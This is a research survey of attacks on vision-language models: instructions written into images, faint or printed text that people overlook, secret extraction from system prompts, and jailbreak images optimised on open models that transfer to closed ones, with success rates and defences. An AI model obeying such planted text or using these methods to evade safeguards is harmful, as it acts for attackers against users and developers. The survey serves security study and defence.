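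To classify a picture, CLIP picks the label, such as "apple" or "bicycle", whose vector is closest to the picture's. Writing a word on the picture moves the picture's vector towards the word's. Goh and colleagues suggested that some of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept whether it appears as an object or as writing. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) tested 579 one-word labels on 30,940 photos that an open version of CLIP had classified correctly. Some words caused far more errors than others, and a word worked better if its vector was already close to the picture's. Choosing words by this similarity raised the success rate by 21% over choosing them at random.

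Text in an image can mislead both CLIP and a chatbot that accepts images, but only the chatbot can follow it as an instruction, because CLIP only compares vectors. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked chat models simple questions about photos, such as what object was in them. On each photo they wrote either a single word or an instruction to answer with that word. The word alone had little effect, while the instruction often worked. But the words, such as "sorry", weren't plausible answers to the questions, so a believable false label might still have misled the models.

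### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Instructions written in images failed when Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried them on LLaVA and PandaGPT in 2023. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues found in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024) that such instructions sometimes worked on better models. They wrote an instruction in a margin above each of 500 pictures, telling the model to drop the user's task and do a different one. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used vision model, did only the attacker's task in 17.0% of cases and did it correctly in 92.9% of those, an attack success rate of 15.8%. The rate was 6.6% for an early Gemini model and no more than 1.8% for three open models.

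Across the five models, attack success correlated strongly with accuracy on a test of reading text in images (r = 0.86). But with only five models, p ≈ 0.06, and the models that read text better were also better at the tasks themselves. Reading wasn't the only obstacle, since GPT-4V read the instructions well but followed them more often when the researchers typed them.

Cheng and colleagues later found models that read the text but almost never obeyed it. The table gives their results for instructions to answer "sorry", with and without a sentence in the user's prompt telling the model to ignore text in the image. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered exactly "sorry".

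| Model | Attack success | With the prompt to ignore text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B to 34B | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 72B | 69% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 90% | 42% |
| InternVL 2.5, 8B / 38B / 78B | 0.1% / 26% / 2% | 0% / 12% / 0% |
| Ovis 2, 8B / 16B / 34B | 9% / 39% / 14% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 50% |

The smaller models could usually copy out the instruction when Cheng and colleagues asked them to, so their resistance came from not acting on text they could read. In the LLaVA and Qwen families, only the largest model was vulnerable, while in the other two families the mid-sized model was the most vulnerable. Size may not be the cause, because models in the same family can be built on different language models.

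Success also depended on which word the injected text asked for. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 77% of the time when the image contained an instruction to do so, but "suicide" only 0.5% of the time. Refusal training probably explains this gap, and may also explain the result for malicious code in BIPIA.

Cheng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models give instructions in images priority over typed ones. With the typed instruction to ignore the image's text, no attack succeeded more than half the time, and the researchers never compared an instruction in an image with the same instruction typed.

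### How legible the text has to be

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested four models on 1,000 harmful requests that already contained jailbreak techniques, comparing typed requests with the same requests shown as black text on a white image. A typed message told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so the image didn't have to compete with another task. The researchers turned off the hosting service's extra filters for the three closed models.

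| Model | Smallest text | Most effective size | Typed | Gap (image minus typed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% | −27.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% | −25.0 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% | −9.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% | −0.7 points |

Success rose steeply as the text grew from 6 to about 10 pixels high and then levelled off. Small differences above that size mean little, because two runs at the same size differed by up to five percentage points.

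Distortions that left the letters clear, such as inverted colours, also had little effect on the rate. Heavy blurring cut it from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral. Rotating the text by 30 degrees halved Mistral's rate. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, a larger relative drop, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

They then asked whether success depends on how closely the image's embedding matches that of the typed request. For a request p drawn as an image I, they used a separate embedding model to compute

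d = ‖ v(I)/‖v(I)‖ − t(p)/‖t(p)‖ ‖

where v(I) is the image's vector and t(p) is the text's. Scaling both vectors to length 1 means that d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so d is 0 if they point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 for the smallest text to 1.090 for the largest, which corresponds to a rise in cos θ from about 0.20 to 0.41.

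Across the 12 text sizes, a smaller distance went with a higher success rate on every model, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.80 for one embedding model and −0.81 to −0.93 for the other. But most of this correlation comes from the two smallest sizes, which the models often couldn't read. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published averages range from −0.59 to +0.80, and for Claude they are positive with both embedding models. The distance therefore seems to measure whether text is legible, and is little help in predicting which legible text will work. It also can't explain why the same images succeeded about ten times as often on Mistral as on GPT-4o.

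### Why typed text often works better

Researchers often explain image jailbreaks by saying that safety training covers mostly text. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite FigStep, an earlier attack that wrote harmful requests in images and succeeded 82.5% of the time on open models. But in their own tests on GPT-4o and Claude, typed requests worked better, which seems to contradict that explanation.

However, the requests in their test contained jailbreaks that people or programs had developed for text, and some of these may not work as images. Requests with strings computed by GCG, the gradient-based text attack, succeeded on GPT-4o 76% of the time when typed and 5% of the time as images, possibly because the strings depend on exact tokens. (On Qwen3-VL they worked equally well in both forms.) So the lower rates for images don't show that safety training protects better against requests in images.

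*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) suggests how both findings can be true. It treats refusing harmful requests and following instructions as separate behaviours, both of which are weaker for images. A harmful request that a model would refuse if typed can be more likely to succeed as an image, because the model refuses less. Weaker refusals don't help an injection that asks for an ordinary action, and it is less likely to work as an image because the model follows instructions less reliably.

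To measure only how often models follow instructions, they gave six recent models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to write in French and to write in German. When given only one instruction, the models nearly always followed it, whether it was typed or drawn in an image. When given both, one typed and one drawn, they followed the typed one at least twice as often as the drawn one, and Kimi K2.6 did so about 300 times as often. Failure to read the image can't explain this difference, since the same models followed drawn instructions when those were the only ones given.

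The preference for typed instructions over those in images appears to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Typed injections succeeded 2.4% of the time on the untuned version of Qwen3.5 9B and 69.0% of the time on the tuned version. The success rate for the same injections in images rose only from 0% to 4.8%. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models further on harmless instructions drawn as images, image injections succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks.

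They also used this preference as a defence by converting everything an agent's tools return into images of text. On AgentDojo, the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 83% to 42% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 51% to 12% on Kimi K2.6 and from 29% to 8% on GPT-5.4 mini. They then pooled attacks from two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. In AgentDojo's banking environment, at least one of these attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 98% of cases with typed text and 10% with images. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate only fell from 100% to 98%, so the defence barely helped.

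Converting text to images lowers a model's performance when exact characters matter. GPT-5.4 mini solved 66% of a set of real programming problems with typed text but 56% with images, because one misread character can spoil an edit to a program.

### Text that people don't notice

An attacker usually wants the model to read the text and people to overlook it. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured the conflict between these aims on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. They overlaid everyday photos with instructions to output a fixed string. Twelve wordings in bright, obvious text succeeded 73% to 100% of the time.

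They then tried to hide the text. A program found large, plain areas such as a pavement or the sky and wrote the instruction there in a colour close to the area's average. Text slightly lighter than the background was the most successful, working 64% of the time. Text in the average colour itself worked 18% of the time. Blending each letter into the pixels behind it hid the text best but never worked more than 10% of the time.

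The 64% figure comes from easy conditions. The model received only the photo, with no question from a user, so the instruction written in the image was the only one it had. Nagaraja and colleagues also judged how well the text was hidden from its colour and the changes to the pixels, and didn't test whether people noticed it.

Text on a physical object has to stay readable despite distance, angle and blur. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) printed instructions on objects such as paper bags and posters and placed them in view of a vehicle's camera. The attacker didn't know what the user had asked. The researchers chose wordings that an open model could read reliably in simulated scenes, and put the object where CLIP's attention was highest.

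The vehicle navigated using one of six models, all from 2024 or earlier. Attacks succeeded 80% to 98% of the time in the main test. An attack counted as a success if the target word appeared anywhere in the response, which is lenient because a word like "stop" can appear in an ordinary navigation answer. The instructions also addressed the model by the name the researchers had given it. In a small demonstration with four models, all four obeyed an instruction that used the right name, and none obeyed one that used a different name.

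At one metre, attacks succeeded 81% to 99% of the time, but at five metres they succeeded only 5% to 36% of the time. In Ling and colleagues' physical tests, success fell to between 3% and 31% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, although they describe the attack as highly robust to viewing angle.

Ten volunteers rated how easily they could read the text, and they often read it better than the models did. In simulation, they rated the text four out of five when the object it was on filled 5% of the picture. Yet in eight of the 12 tests at that size, attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time. This is the worst situation for an attacker, because people can read a message that the model often can't.

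The better a model reads text in images, the easier it is for an attacker to hide instructions from people. Cheng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could copy out near-white text on white or near-black text on black, which people can barely see. The models didn't always act on such text. When the text was mostly transparent, the attack succeeded 49% of the time on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, compared with 90% for solid text.

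*Repeat-After-Me* tested newer models with injections meant to make them call a tool. As the text faded into the page, the success rate fell only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 47% to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The test recorded only whether the attack worked, so it is unclear whether these two models failed to read the faint text or read it and ignored it. Making the text small also reduced the success rate much more on these two models than on Gemini.

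A model's ability to read text in images can also help defenders, since a screening model can check images for text that people would miss. Masking all the text in a scene was the strongest defence that Ling and colleagues tried, but it also hides signs that a navigation system needs to read. Masking only selected keywords kept the useful text but let more attacks through.

### Recent models and agents

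The tool-call tests in *Repeat-After-Me* show how well a written instruction works when it competes with a real request. In each of 100 cases, the user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attacker could add one line of text to the scan. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details.

Instructions that only described the attacker's task rarely worked. The new method's text included the beginning of the response the attacker wanted and an instruction for the target model to start with it. The target could then comply and still answer the user. An attacking model revised the wording over up to 1,600 tries, based on the target's responses.

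The next table compares the two methods, and then shows what three defences did to the revised attacks.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the attacker's task | 9% | 0% | 18% |
| New method after revision | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Defence: prompt to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Defence: halve the resolution, then enlarge | 4% | 25% | 57% |
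| Defence: supply the extracted text, marked untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Nearly all of the improvement on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came from the repeated attempts. A single, unrevised attempt with the new method worked 6% and 4% of the time, respectively. A test with a few fixed images would therefore have made both models look safe. The defences probably look better than they are, because the attacker didn't get to revise the images in response to them.

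Making a model reveal private information was easier than making it call a tool. The system prompt contained invented personal details and an order to keep them secret, but the attack extracted the targeted detail 90% to 99% of the time on these three models. The text only had to make the model begin a sentence that would naturally end with the secret.

Images can also succeed where typed text fails, even though the models are more likely to follow typed instructions. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a public chat channel. OpenClaw wraps strangers' messages in warnings not to follow instructions inside them. Typed attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even after 1,600 revisions, but a basic typed attack combined with an optimised image worked 90% of the time. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the image raised the success rate from 32% to 100%. The easier route therefore depends on what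 the developer has defended as well as on which instructions the model is more likely to follow.

These results may overstate the danger to computer-use agents. The researchers supplied each image in the user's message. They expect the attack to work less well if the image comes from a tool, as a screenshot often does, because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority. Attacks on agents that read screenshots rarely succeeded in the Gray Swan contest or in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.

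Converting text into images doesn't protect such agents, because the injection is already in an image. They also have to act on some of the text they see, such as the label on a button or the steps in a dialogue box. Zhang and colleagues found that training on harmless images weakened the preference for typed instructions, and they warn that training models for this work could do the same. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests mobile agents on 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, with injections placed only where an app's other users could plausibly have written something. An attacker therefore needs only an account on the app, not access to the phone or the model.

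## Do images optimised on open weights work on other models?

The strongest models have closed weights, so an attacker can't optimise an image on them directly. The attacker can instead optimise it on open-weight models, called surrogates, and hope it transfers to the closed model. How often this works depends mostly on the attacker's goal. Images meant to make a closed model describe the wrong thing now transfer well. Images meant to make it answer requests it would otherwise refuse transfer much less often, and images meant to force an exact tool call almost never transfer.

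### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open-weight VLMs. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single image that makes a model answer many different harmful requests. They optimised the image with the same kind of loss as Bagdasaryan and colleagues, summed over many harmful requests and, in some tests, several models. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the models' answers were.

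In the first experiment, each image was optimised on one of 30 models. The image always jailbroke that model in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. But it had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. In the second experiment, three images were each optimised on a different group of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

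Next, they tested transfer where it should be easy, between four models that had started with the same image encoder, language model and connector (the small network that joins the two) but had trained on partly different data. An image optimised on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model attacked. Images also partly transferred to later versions of the same model, but the effect weakened with further training. Images optimised on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score of the version after three passes from its normal 30% to only about 40%.

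Attacks transferred much better when the attacker had many near-copies of the target. Images optimised on eight of them worked almost as well as images optimised on the target itself. The exception was a target whose connector was trained alone before being trained together with the language model. No image transferred to it, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how a model feeds image features into its language model is critical.

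### Why text might transfer better

These results contrast with those for GCG, the gradient-based text attack. Schaeffer and colleagues note that strings made with GCG on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, but they cite later work that disputes how universal such strings are.

They tentatively suggest that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. There are vastly more possible images than short texts, as Qi and colleagues had also pointed out: about 10 to the power of 1.9 million for the images in this study, compared with about 10¹⁰⁴ for a 20-token string. The optimiser can therefore exploit the quirks of one model, or of eight at once, without finding an image that works on models in general. This would explain why attacking eight models at once was no harder than attacking one.

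However, the number of pixels can't be the whole reason, because image classifiers also take large images and adversarial images often transfer between them. *Repeat-After-Me* suggests that the size of the output matters too. A classifier chooses one of K labels, while a VLM with a vocabulary of N tokens can write Nᴸ different texts of L tokens, so forcing one particular text is a much narrower goal than changing a label.

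*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks on its internal representations usually can't. Suppose one model computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w converts this into an output. A second model has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so the two models always give the same output and any change to x affects both equally. But if an attacker adds δ to the representation, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first model has an average effect of zero on the second, and the typical size of that effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or 1.2% when H is 4,096.

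Gupta and colleagues apply this argument to images by treating an image attack as more like a change to the language model's internal representations than a change to its input. Although pixels are input to the VLM, the language model inside it receives an image as vectors from the connector, and only text is its input in the usual sense. They found that no two of the VLMs they compared had similar vectors. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors against the language model alone, the attacks did transfer. This result supports their explanation, but it isn't a practical attack because a real attacker usually can't insert vectors.

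They also optimised GCG strings on pairs of VLMs from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, and tried them on 14 others. Some strings worked 100% of the time on one new model but never on another, so text attacks can transfer between these models, but not reliably.

### A less exact target

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, blame the optimisation method. Their attack, UltraBreak, uses only one surrogate, Qwen2-VL 7B, and changes the usual method in three ways:

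- It moves, rotates and resizes the image at random during optimisation, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain useful.
- It penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine noise that suits only the surrogate.
- It rewards answers that are close in meaning to the target answer, where the usual loss rewards only the exact words.

The first two constraints make a good image harder to find. With the usual loss, a slight change to the image can make the loss jump, and the optimiser gets stuck. Cui and colleagues call this a spiky loss landscape. If the target answer begins with "Sure", for example, the usual loss does not reward "Certainly". Rewarding answers with similar meanings smooths the landscape.

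The attack needs both the constraints and the new, smoother loss. On AdvBench, the full attack succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, a model it hadn't been optimised on. Success fell to 2% without the constraints and to 3% with the usual loss. A spiky loss landscape therefore explains only part of the earlier failures, because images made with the smoother loss but no constraints also rarely transferred.

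On five open models other than the surrogate, UltraBreak raised the average success rate from 6% with no attack to 52% on AdvBench, and from 41% to 71% on SafeBench. But the attacker also adds text to each request telling the model how to begin its answer. With this text and no image, LLaVA 1.6 complied with 91% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 93% with the image. The image made much more difference on the other models. Because the attacker controls the typed request, these results concern jailbreaks by a user, not indirect prompt injection.

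The gains on closed models were smaller. Average success on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20% to 32%, on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. The published percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model. If so, the gain on each model is only about 1.5 standard errors, though the combined gain is unlikely to be chance. Cui and colleagues don't report testing the added text without the image on these models, so the text may account for some of the gain.

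Transfer also depended on how capable the surrogate and target models were. In tests on Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, it generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. All three closed models were small or old, so the results are weak evidence about current flagships.

### Making a closed model see something else

Other researchers have had much more success with an easier goal, making a closed model describe a picture as if it were a different one. They choose a target picture, such as a photo of a dog, and change the original so that public image encoders represent it in the same way:

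maximise cos( g(x + δ), g(x′) ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here g is an encoder such as CLIP, x is the original image, δ is the change and x′ is the target picture. The attacker doesn't need a language model and never queries the closed one. The attack relies on the closed model's encoder having learned features similar to g's.

Early versions of these images rarely worked on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, cite one attack that succeeded 22% of the time on Bard. They found that the changes in failed images resembled evenly spread noise, and that models often described these images vaguely, as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, matches random crops of the image to the target and uses several encoders together. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.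 Matching the whole image instead produced the closest match on the surrogate models but transferred worst to other models, another sign of overfitting to the surrogates.

Newer models are still vulnerable to these attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved M-Attack by averaging the gradients from many crops, because even heavily overlapping crops gave almost unrelated gradients. The improved attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also matched small regions of the two pictures, and varied the image's brightness and colour during optimisation. In August 2026, this attack worked 67% of the time on average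 across five recent closed models.

The rates depend heavily on the test. Jia and colleagues asked each model to describe both the altered image and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of 0.5 out of 1 counted as success, which roughly means the descriptions shared a main subject. In their tests, the improved M-Attack succeeded 32% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhao and colleagues reported 61% for the same attack on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer model might be more vulnerable, but the two teams also used different surrogates, which could explain much of the gap.

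### From a wrong description to a chosen sentence

A photo of a dog can make a model write about a dog, but no natural photo corresponds to a sentence such as "Search ICML website". *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore optimises the image to match both a picture of the written sentence and the sentence's text embedding. It also lays a faint copy of the words over the original image.

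When models were asked to describe the images, the reported success rates were 74% on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. The paper describes this test as requiring the exact sentence, but a reply counted as a success if a judge scored its similarity to that sentence above 0.3 out of 1. The average similarity on GPT-4o was only 0.34. Even if every failed reply scored zero, the successful ones averaged less than 0.46, so many can't have been close to the intended sentence.

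A second test gives better evidence that the images can control a model's wording. Ding and colleagues tried to make the models answer science questions with a stock phrase meaning that no option was correct. This worked 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-5 and 2% on Claude 4.5. Average similarity to the phrase was 0.82 on GPT-4o and 0.58 on GPT-5, so nearly all the successful replies must have matched it closely. The phrase was short and a natural reply to a multiple-choice question, which probably made it easier to produce than an unrelated command.

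*Repeat-After-Me* tested whether the same method could make newer models call a tool or leak private details, which are harder goals. The attack extracted the right detail in at most 1% of cases. It produced the tool call in 10% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and never on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The paper presents a rival attack, so its researchers may have tuned this one less carefully than the inventors would have.

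They also built their own stronger gradient attack. They optimised images to make three small open VLMs produce the exact target output, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The attack never worked on any of the six models tested, including two larger models from the same families as the small ones.

### Is weak transfer a property of the models?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that vision-language models may be more robust to transfer attacks than classifiers or language models, but added that better optimisation might change their findings. Gupta and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the structure of the models, while Cui and colleagues attribute it to the early attacks. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies of closed models pursued different goals.

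| Attacker's goal | Study | Closed models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe another picture | Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra / GPT-6.1 Sol / Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60% / 61% / 97% |
| Describe another picture | Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol / Claude Opus 5 / Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% / 76% / 81% |
| Write something like a set sentence | Ding and colleagues | GPT-5 / Gemini 2.5 / Claude 4.5 | 53% / 81% / 7% |
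| Answer harmful requests | Cui and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano / Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / Claude 3 Haiku | 39% / 42% / 16% (no attack: 26% / 28% / 6%) |
| Make an exact tool call | *Repeat-After-Me* | GPT-5.5 / Claude Opus 4.7 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% / 0% / 10% at best |

Misdescription transfers to models from late 2026, so weak transfer can't be a general property of VLMs. The models' age doesn't explain the pattern either, because the models in the first two rows are mostly newer than those in the others. Lenient judging inflates some rates, especially in the third row, but it can't explain why attacks succeed on most attempts at misdescription and almost none at exact tool calls.

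An attack's goal affects transfer more than the size of the changes to the image. Jia and colleagues caused misdescriptions while changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, whereas even unlimited changes failed to force an exact output. Smaller changes do make misdescription attacks less effective, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to the GPT-6 models remains poor at the smallest limit they tried.

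A likely reason that misdescription attacks work on other models is that nearly all VLMs learn to recognise the same everyday things. If several public encoders represent an altered image as a dog, a private encoder probably will too, and each model's own connector can pass that on to its language model. This would explain why the attacks work even though Gupta and colleagues found that connectors produce very different vectors. Models may not share a comparable feature for dropping a refusal or calling a certain tool.

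Written words may come closest to working across models, because models learn to read text in images. UltraBreak's constraints produced patterns that resemble letters. When Ding and colleagues stopped matching their images to a picture of the sentence, their success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22%. Plainly written instructions also transfer better than optimised pixels. In *Repeat-After-Me*, an attacker revised text against Claude Opus 4.7 and then wrote it on images. These images triggered the exact tool call the attacker wanted 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

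### Building on open models

Keeping a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model private protects it less than it might seem to, because an attacker can develop attacks on the original. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and found that the resulting versions had very similar internal representations, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the representations of one version often worked just as well on another. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that text jailbreaks developed on a pretrained model transferred to its fine-tuned versions significantly better than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models.

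Images optimised on an open model by ordinary methods seldom work once the model is fine-tuned, but attackers can prepare for fine-tuning. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) optimises an image while simulating how fine-tuning might change the image encoder's weights, and adds text that steers the model towards the desired answer. Attacks optimised on the original Qwen2-VL models succeeded more than 86.5% of the time on various fine-tuned versions, including some that had received extra safety training. A company that deploys a fine-tuned model should therefore test its product with attacks optimised on the base model, and shouldn't assume the product is secure because simpler ones fail.

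Reusing only a public image encoder gives attackers white-box access to the part of the system targeted by attacks that make a model misdescribe an image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that an earlier encoder-based method effectively assumes that the surrogate's encoder resembles the target's, which is true when a company uses the public encoder unchanged. For jailbreaks, however, a shared encoder was not enough for transfer in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues.

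Training the encoder further may help protect a model from these images. *VEAttack* (2025) found that images optimised on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 rarely worked on other models, and attributed this to how far those encoders' features had moved from CLIP's. However, a company that modifies its encoder needs to know whether images optimised on other encoders work on its own, which this didn't test. The results on commercial models also show that keeping an encoder private doesn't reliably prevent attacks that make a model misdescribe an image.

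Cleaning up images before the model receives them only partly protects it. In a test by Jia and colleagues on six closed models, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood cut it to 60.5%. The 100 image pairs in this test were easier to attack than the full set of 1,000, where the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time without a defence. If a wrong description could trigger a purchase or approve a document, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on the same image.
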